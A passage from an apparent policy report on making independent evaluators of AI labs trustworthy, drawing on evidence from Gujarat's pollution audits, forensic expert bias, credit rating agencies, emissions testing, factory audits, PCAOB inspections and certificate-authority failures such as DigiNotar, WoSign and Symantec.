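The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and independent rechecking in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, and the new system began only in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot steer a plant towards a friendly firm, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the study, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that on-site rechecking had still not started four years later, and that officials reviewed the auditors' paperwork instead. 3ie suggests shortages of staff and money, and the influence of existing auditors, as possible reasons. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but kept letting plants certify themselves.

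Gujarat therefore kept the parts that are cheap to run through software and dropped the part that checked whether reports were accurate. Nobody has tested this reduced version in an experiment, and by the researchers' reasoning it leaves room for side payments.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on power stations, refineries and other industrial units. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, describes mismatches between the auditors' data and readings from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. The board had not published the audit reports, so residents could not check them. The chapter concludes that the scheme's purpose had been "defeated". It does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they are not evidence that auditors had gone back to understating plants'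 pollution. The state also abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, which probably made rechecking harder.

India has since written random assignment into national law. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require it for environmental audits, but leave the fees to later guidelines. Two other clauses refer to audits that the company under review assigns, so companies may keep some power to choose their auditors. Auditors who disclose information about a project without authorisation commit misconduct, so outsiders will find it hard to check their work. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme (National Productivity Council, *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*). In late May the council was still promising that application forms for auditors would be available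 soon.

### Bias without dishonesty

Many of Gujarat's auditors probably lied, since the usual fee would not have paid for the samples they reported. But even an auditor who does all the work and tries to be fair could be biased.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers recruited experienced practitioners for a two-day workshop on tests for assessing sexually violent offenders, in return for paid consulting. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert then used two standard risk tests to score the same four offenders from real case files.

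Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference was larger on the test that left more to the expert's judgement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Because the researchers assigned each expert to a side, lawyers picking sympathetic experts cannot explain the result. In real cases, such selection probably adds to the bias. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, in which those more opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

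Experts find this bias hard to see in themselves. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun," Murrie says in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and recommend willpower and introspection as remedies. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that experts who join one side feel part of a team, and then give more weight to evidence that fits its case.

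Murrie's experts might still have deliberately skewed their scores to please whoever had hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, removed that motive by also asking people for their opinion in private. They put 112 people, mostly young adults and none recruited as an auditor, into groups of four. Two people in each group played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two each advised one of them. The advisers first gave their clients a public recommendation on the price. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

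The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Their estimates of the effect add up to about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some the chance of future business from the client. The private estimates were biased under all three arrangements, with no significant difference between them. This is only weak evidence that pay does not affect private estimates, because there were just 56 advisers and the sums were small. But in the public recommendations, only 17% of advisers hoping for future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. Most of the changes they proposed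 pushed the price further in the client's favour.

In another experiment with 112 people, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met the client had a bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. Advisers were also overconfident. More than half bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were that close.

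Moore and colleagues also tested professionals, giving five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when they imagined that the company had hired them, and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor. The effect was modest, but the client was imaginary and the participants had reason to be on guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form's title mentioned auditor bias.

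In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing. The private estimates support that view, though the advisers had already argued for their clients and may have persuaded themselves. The same could happen to a firm that judges a safety file it helped to write, and penalties for lying would not correct an error the firm sincerely believes.

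### From 473 factories to a few AI labs

A regulator could appoint and pay the evaluator even if there were only one lab, and the evaluator would then no longer lose that lab's fees by reporting bad news. The appointment might also reduce unintentional bias, since the auditors in Moore's experiment were stricter when they imagined working for an investor.

Random assignment is less useful when there are few evaluators to choose from. If three evaluators are qualified to test a certain kind of model, the one that tests a lab this year has a 70% chance of drawing the same lab at least once in the next three rounds. With 27 firms, the number that worked in Gujarat's reformed system in its second year, the chance would be about 11%. Evaluators and labs that expect to meet again have more opportunity to trade favours. The evaluator's staff may also hope for jobs at the lab, regardless of who pays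 the fee.

Yearly draws would also waste effort, because an evaluator needs time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books. For AI, a public body could appoint an evaluator for two or three years and then replace it with another. The drawback is that the evaluator and the lab would have a longer relationship. Moore's experiment offers little guidance on the effects of this, because its advisers spent only a few minutes getting to know their clients.

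A small market also makes it hard to tell whether a reform works. Suppose a regulator appointed evaluators for three of six labs, chosen at random, and all three then received worse reports than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the appointments had no effect. Randomising individual evaluations would give more data, but tests of the same lab's models are not independent.

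Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, the second team could put the same kind of probe in the same chimney. A second AI evaluator could catch invented results and careless work by rerunning the same test on the same version of a model, but if the test was too easy, both evaluators would miss the same danger. Paying evaluators for agreement could make this worse, since each would have a reason to report what it expected the other to find.

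Murrie's result suggests a cheaper precaution for the parts of an evaluation that require judgement, such as deciding whether a model's answer would really help someone build a pathogen. A regulator could have specialists grade the answers without telling them which lab made the model or who was paying. Some graders might recognise a model by its style, but most of the grading could be done this way at little extra cost.

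Repeating entire evaluations would be more expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess that an evaluation at their lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, fully repeating one evaluation in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each. Gujarat's whole experimental package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' extra spending on pollution control, and the state still did not keep the back-checks.

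## Statistical studies of ratings, inspections and audits

Few regulators let researchers assign auditors at random, as Gujarat's did. Most other evidence on private checkers comes from the ordinary records of rating agencies, garages and inspection firms. Clients in these records often chose their own checker, which can badly distort comparisons.

Suppose one AI evaluator reports every fault in a model and another reports only half. Careful labs, whose models have two faults each, hire the strict evaluator, while careless labs, whose models have ten, hire the lenient one. The strict evaluator then reports two faults per model and the lenient one five, so anyone comparing their reports would conclude that the lenient evaluator was the stricter of the two. To avoid this mistake, researchers look for cases in which two checkers judged the same thing, or in which the checking arrangement changed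 while the client stayed the same.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Rating agencies once charged investors to see their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

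When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered interest rates on the bonds by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving issuers an average of $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

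Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so an improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change. A general change in S&P's methods is also unlikely, because Jiang and colleagues found higher ratings only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, who had more to gain from a good rating. However, they compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults. If S&P was too harsh before 1974, its new ratings could have been more accurate.

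Rating agencies can profit from giving generous ratings. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* examined a recalibration in which Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency, gave their clients higher ratings. The clients could borrow more cheaply, and the two agencies collected larger fees and gained market share.

Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. Two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider when the investments were larger and older. An investor with large stakes in both a lab and its evaluator could create the same conflict, and a ban on labs owning evaluators would not prevent it.

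The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces more informative and less biased ratings than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while inflating every rating by the same amount. An AI evaluator could likewise rank models correctly by risk and still pass one that is too dangerous to release.

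The defenders have stronger evidence when they criticise investor payment. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an upgrade lets them hold less capital against a risky bond with a high yield. Companies that want to use a powerful AI model might also prefer a lenient evaluator if the law let them use only certified models. Having the lab's customers pay for evaluations, instead of the lab, would therefore not guarantee honest reports.

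### The arrival of a third agency

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until Fitch expanded through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share of ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in an industry group that includes airlines, shipping and trucking. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences between industries to study how the two older agencies responded to competition. The study calculated Fitch's share from about 1.1 million bond ratings and compared that share with nearly 20,000 yearly ratings of companies.

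The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine and became less certain.

The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. Many funds and regulators divide borrowers into "investment grade" and riskier "speculative grade". In one version of the analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

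Something else could have caused both Fitch's growth and the decline in rating quality, because Fitch's presence across industries was not random. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities. Fitch's growth in an industry did not follow that industry's borrowing or profits. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large market share as where it had a small one, so companies in those industries were probably not harder to judge. Issuers could not easily have shopped for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

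Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect one. They did not observe the agencies' motives. They also studied only corporate ratings, so their results provide little evidence about the complex mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

### Garages that need to keep their customers

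Drivers in many US states must have their cars' exhaust tested. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 27 states that let several licensed private firms do the testing and 11 that ran their own facilities. An inspector can help a driver by retesting a borderline car until it passes. A dishonest one can divert the exhaust from the equipment or test a cleaner car instead.

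Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Price rules left them little room to compete by charging less.

Nobody retested the cars, so some of the difference in pass rates could reflect cleaner cars in areas with many garages. Cleaner cars would not explain why garages with more rivals lost more of the drivers they failed. Drivers have a reason to prefer lenient garages because they want to pass and other people breathe most of the pollution. A lab that needs a certificate from an IVO has a similar reason to prefer a lenient IVO if the public would bear most of the harm from an unsafe model.

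### Where competition has helped

Competition has improved some other kinds of checking. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found benefits from competition among equity analysts, who forecast companies' results and recommend shares. The analysts' income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. A bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years, so a bad rating can go unnoticed for much longer.

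Becker and Milbourn also describe a study of insurance companies' credit ratings, which found that ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, until then the only agency in that market. The result depends on a particular model of what each rating should have been, but it suggests that a second verifier can be useful even if adding more would do harm. They also cite a study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, when Fitch was only beginning to gain ground in many industries.

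Competition therefore seems to raise quality when the people choosing the checker want accuracy and can soon recognise mistakes, but it encourages leniency when they want a pass and errors stay hidden. AI evaluation is currently closer to the second case, so these studies point to increasing leniency among competing IVOs, not the "race to the top" that Fathom expects. Competition could still help with claims that customers can quickly check themselves, such as how often a model makes errors in routine code.

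### Who finds violations in a factory

Clothing and electronics brands hire inspection firms to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, describe this case and then examine a much larger set of factory audits. One of the world's largest inspection firms gave them records from 2004 to 2009 on condition that they did not name it. The records covered 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Each factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare reports on the same factory when the auditors or the payer changed. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, and the estimated differences were:

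| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or an intermediary paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The most highly trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
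| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

Brands nearly always decided who paid for an audit, and interviews suggested that they did not base this decision on a factory's violations. The difference of 0.6, or about 8%, is therefore probably not only due to better factories paying for their own audits. Few factories appear to have chosen their auditor, whereas AI labs often choose the evaluator as well as paying it, so the effect could be larger for AI labs.

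Returning auditors may have grown friendly with managers or kept looking for the problems they already knew about. Factories also tend to fix problems over time, but Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier audits. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, similarly found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but were no less likely to default.

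Both results support rotating auditors, and Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual staff. A regulator that appointed an AI evaluator for several years could require it to rotate the staff on its team, although the effect of familiarity in factories was only about 4%.

Factory auditors trained in practical skills, such as detecting a falsified payroll, reported more violations, but graduate degrees made no detectable difference. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. AI evaluators might similarly gain more from practice at drawing out a model's hidden abilities than from another degree, but nobody has tested this on a comparable scale.

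Managers of inspection firms told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to female auditors, which may partly explain why female auditors found more violations. This effect would not apply to an automated test of an AI model, though it might matter in interviews with a lab's staff.

Availability, language skills and the need for a qualified lead auditor determined who went to each factory, so managers probably were not sending the strictest people to the worst sites. But the researchers had no count of violations apart from the auditors' own reports, so a team that reported more violations could have been either more observant or fussier. Factory auditors also worked from a fixed list of items, such as blocked exits and missing first-aid supplies. AI evaluators have no complete list of dangerous abilities, so the number of problems they report is an even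 less reliable measure of their skill.

### A public inspector for auditors

Enron, a US energy company that had hidden debts and exaggerated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

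Until the early 2000s, large accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. Later that year, after another accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of companies that sell shares or bonds to the US public.

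The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select a sample of audits, usually favouring riskier ones, and the firm cannot choose which they see. They read the auditors' working papers and question the team to judge whether it had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes serious faults in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine auditors or bar them from the work.

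The law firm Cooley explains in *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?* that most of the PCAOB's income comes from compulsory charges on the largest public companies. Its income therefore does not depend on pleasing the firms it inspects. But its inspections are weaker than Gujarat's back-checks, because inspectors mainly examine the auditor's evidence and do not audit the company again. A client that fooled a diligent auditor with forged records could also fool the inspector.

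Studies of PCAOB inspections have found signs of better auditing. Some foreign governments barred the board's inspectors, and *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the staggered introduction of PCAOB oversight, which reached different companies at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was covered, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

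Neither study could show whether an audit opinion was correct. More warnings might mean that auditors had become too cautious, and investors can trust figures that are wrong. Countries that barred inspectors may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect audits. Still, the two studies used different comparisons, and both suggest an improvement.

Inspectors could examine an AI evaluator's work in a similar way if the evaluator kept complete records of its tests, including the prompts, the model's answers and any tests it left out of its report. Like back-checks, these inspections would catch invented results more easily than inadequate tests, because AI evaluators lack the detailed professional standards that auditors have.

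### The PCAOB in late 2026

A public inspector can lose political support. In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated*, the House narrowly passed a budget bill in May that contained the plan, but the PCAOB survived. In December, the Justice Department defended the board in court against a constitutional challenge to its enforcement authority and funding, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025).

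King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) describes a suit by an accountant who also objects to how the government appoints and removes the PCAOB's officers. In June 2026, an appeals court refused to let him sue under a pseudonym but did not settle his constitutional claims.

In November 2026, the PCAOB still had the power under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to set auditing standards, inspect firms and discipline them, though it shares enforcement with the SEC. It approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That month it also created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

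The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), however, proposed that inspectors concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and use reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Examining those systems could reveal a weakness that affects hundreds of audits, but a firm can have excellent procedures and still not follow them. The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If it adopts both proposals, it will rely more on the firms' own controls while removing one of the outside checks on them.

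Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports better results for the six largest firms in August. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points to cuts in the board's staff and resources, and suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to overlook faults at the largest firms. The published results cannot show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient, because either would reduce the number of reported faults. A second team could help to determine which happened by inspecting a random sample of the same audits without seeing the first team's conclusions.

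## Certificate authorities: recorded failures and public logs

Certificate authorities (CAs) are companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Browser makers can make a CA's signature worthless to millions of people by updating Chrome or Firefox. By contrast, the PCAOB can fine an auditor but cannot stop investors from believing the auditor's reports. Browser makers have rejected CAs this way repeatedly since 2011, and they often published their reasons.

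### How a browser decides to trust a website

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate. The certificate contains the site's address, a public key, its start and end dates, and the digital signature of a certificate authority (CA). The browser has a list of the CAs it accepts, called a root store. It checks the signature, the address and the dates, and makes the site prove that it holds the secret key matching the public one. If all the checks pass, the browser encrypts the connection and loads the page.

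Most CAs use their main key to sign certificates for intermediate CAs, which then sign for websites, and the browser follows the signatures back to a name on its list. Accepting one CA therefore means accepting every CA it signs for. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record of one large CA's failures kept by the Firefox maker Mozilla, reports that from 2009 Symantec repeatedly signed for a hub of the US government's certificate system. This apparently made browsers trust certificates from the whole system, including parts that nobody had audited. Symantec seems not to have realised this until early 2016.

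These checks do not tie a website to a particular CA. A Dutch CA could sign a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge, and browsers would accept it, so each CA that browsers trust is another possible point of failure for every site. Site owners can publish a list of the CAs they allow to issue their certificates. CAs must consult this list, but browsers do not, so it does not protect against an attacker who controls a CA.

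A false certificate is useful only to someone who can also intercept a visitor's traffic, such as a hacker on the same network or a government with influence over internet providers. The attacker can then pose as the real site and read everything the visitor sends it.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures, and government services such as vehicle registration. In 2011 an intruder took control of its systems. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, published an interim report that September (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*) and a longer one the following year (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012, *Black Tulip*).

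The intruder got in on 17 June through DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software. By 1 July the intruder had moved through the office network to the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept those servers in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN and interlocking doors, but staff could reach them over the internal network. All of them belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and a weak password gave access to every one. Fox-IT found no antivirus software on the servers it examined.

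DigiNotar's signing keys were in a separate device, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard. The company had almost no records of when keys were activated. Some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which requires an active key, so the intruder may have found keys ready to use.

The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT eventually identified 531, for names including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service. DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a broken daily test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked those it could find and brought in the security firm that regularly tested its systems. According to Prins, that firm found that the intruder had controlled two of the CA servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later found that the intruder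 had compromised all eight.

By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the attack. But it had not revoked a false certificate for Google's services, and its system had no record of that certificate's serial number. When a browser checked a serial number that DigiNotar's status server did not recognise, the server normally returned "good".

From early August, an attacker used the certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses. About 95% were Iranian, and most of the rest seemed to belong to services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain, because people can share an address and one person can use several. The attacker could have read these users' email, stolen the cookies that kept them logged in and used their mailboxes to reset passwords on other sites.

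On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome ran extra checks on certificates for Google's own sites, and the certificate presented to this user had failed them. Without those checks, the attack might have continued much longer.

The intruder had also tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on the compromised servers. Fox-IT therefore could not rule out further false certificates, and nobody could rely on the genuine ones either. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

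### A public record of certificates

Google had no way to look up the certificates that certificate authorities had issued in its name. After the DigiNotar attack, Ben Laurie and colleagues at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search.

Before issuing a certificate, a CA sends a near-final version to several logs. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours, and the CA places these promises in the finished certificate. Chrome began rejecting new certificates without them in 2018, Apple followed later that year, and Firefox did so in 2025. A CA can still issue an unlogged certificate, but those browsers will reject it.

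A CA or a hacker might want to remove an embarrassing entry, so the logs use a structure called a hash tree to make changes visible. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The log hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes and then one, called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any certificate would change its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

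An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To check certificate 3 in a log of eight, an outsider hashes it and requests three other hashes from the log: the hash of certificate 4, the joint hash of certificates 1 and 2, and the joint hash of certificates 5 to 8. The outsider combines them in order and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the log's size adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte of data.

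A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without altering or deleting old ones. Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log held four certificates, and the log now holds eight. The log supplies the joint hash of certificates 5 to 8. The outsider combines this hash with the saved root, and the result should equal the new root. If the operator had changed certificate 2, the result would not match the new root.

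These proofs do not show that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could keep two versions, each consistent with its own past, and show the site's owner the one that omits a false certificate. To catch this, outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

Monitors do most of this work. They are programs that download new log entries and alert site owners to certificates issued in their names. Browsers usually check only the log's signed promise to include a certificate, because requesting an inclusion proof at every visit would slow browsing and reveal to the log's operator which sites people visit. The system therefore depends on other people to check that the promised certificates appear in the logs.

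### What the logs exposed

In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec replied that it had created 23 test certificates covering five organisations without the owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec had to update its report repeatedly, and the practice was found to date back to 2009. Symantec's staff had access to the secret keys and could have impersonated the sites, but no such attack appears in Mozilla's record.

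The logs also helped to catch a CA that had put false dates on its certificates. CAs had to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, by 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the CA chooses. Some companies still needed SHA-1 for old equipment such as card payment terminals, so they wanted certificates backdated to 2015.

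Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, a 2016 investigation of a Chinese certificate authority and an Israeli one, examined 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign. All were dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, at times spread over 24 hours, although WoSign's staff normally issued this type on working days, with a visible gap for lunch. Six of the certificates contained signed promises from public logs to record them, dated 10 to 28 days after the certificates themselves. The usual difference was about three hours. Three of the promises dated from January 2016, after the ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates took effect.

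WoSign blamed delays and a software fault for the six and maintained that most of the others were genuine. It had also bought StartCom without telling Mozilla, although the rules required it to disclose the purchase. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), representatives of the two companies denied the backdating and the purchase until Mozilla had enough data to prove them.

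Logs are also useful for research. Kumar and colleagues, in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), used software to check certificates against the industry's technical rules. Only 0.02% of those issued in 2017 contained errors, largely because a handful of very large CAs rarely made mistakes. Many small CAs still broke the rules regularly. But the software could not tell whether a site's owner had asked for a certificate, so it could have passed DigiNotar's false certificates if they were correctly formatted.

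### What the auditors had signed

CAs must pass regular outside audits to stay in root stores, and they generally hire and pay the auditors themselves. On 1 November 2010, about seven months before the break-in, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates met two European standards. This certification was due to last three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

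The receiver managing DigiNotar's bankruptcy defended the company by pointing out that its auditors had never criticised the decision to put all the CA servers in one Windows domain. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, rejected this argument in its *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012). It ruled that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not prove that the measure is adequate, and that Fox-IT's findings had overturned any presumption that DigiNotar met the standard.

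The receiver also objected that Fox-IT was not independent because DigiNotar had hired it. OPTA replied that such a bias would, if anything, have made the report too favourable to DigiNotar. For the same reason, an unfavourable report from a checker paid by the company it examines is more convincing than a favourable one.

*Weakest Link in the Chain*, by the digital rights group Access Now, argued that a simple security audit would quickly have found DigiNotar's weaknesses. The auditors had disclosed some of the limits of their work. In an earlier report on DigiNotar, de Bruijn (2008) of PricewaterhouseCoopers warned that errors or fraud could go undetected and that later changes could invalidate its conclusions, but such warnings do not help people who see only a padlock in their browser.

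WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young (Hong Kong), reported some problems but not the most dangerous ones. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* records that the auditor noted 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers but did not mention a flaw that let applicants prove control of one website and then add any other to the order. In 2015 a user obtained certificates for github.com through this flaw. WoSign revoked them the next day but did not look for similar cases, and it fixed the flaw two months later in an unrelated update.

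WoSign argued that the problem was too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla answered that the CA was responsible for telling its auditors about known faults. An audit that depends on such disclosures works badly when the CA wants to hide something. But Mozilla also found software almost five years out of date on a WoSign server, which it would have expected the auditors to notice. Mozilla penalized the auditor as well, by no longer accepting audits from Ernst & Young (Hong Kong).

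Many of Symantec's failures involved other companies. Four partner firms could check applicants and issue certificates in Symantec's name. An investigation into CrossCert, a Korean partner, began in January 2017 and eventually confirmed 127 improper certificates. CrossCert's staff had overridden some of Symantec's automatic warnings, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides.

Symantec relied on audits to supervise its partners, but the audits had serious gaps. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money. Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016, and Certisur had never had one of the required types of audit. In its defence, Symantec cited clean audit reports on CrossCert from Ernst & Young's Korean firm, covering July 2015 to June 2016. It added that CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so that year's audit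 could not have caught them.

Some of Symantec's auditors did report problems. Symantec's own 2015 audits listed the test certificates, staff with unauthorised power to issue certificates, and missing or invalid audits for three of the five outside customers that ran their own CAs under Symantec. Mozilla acknowledges that it did not object when it received these reports.

### Removing a large authority

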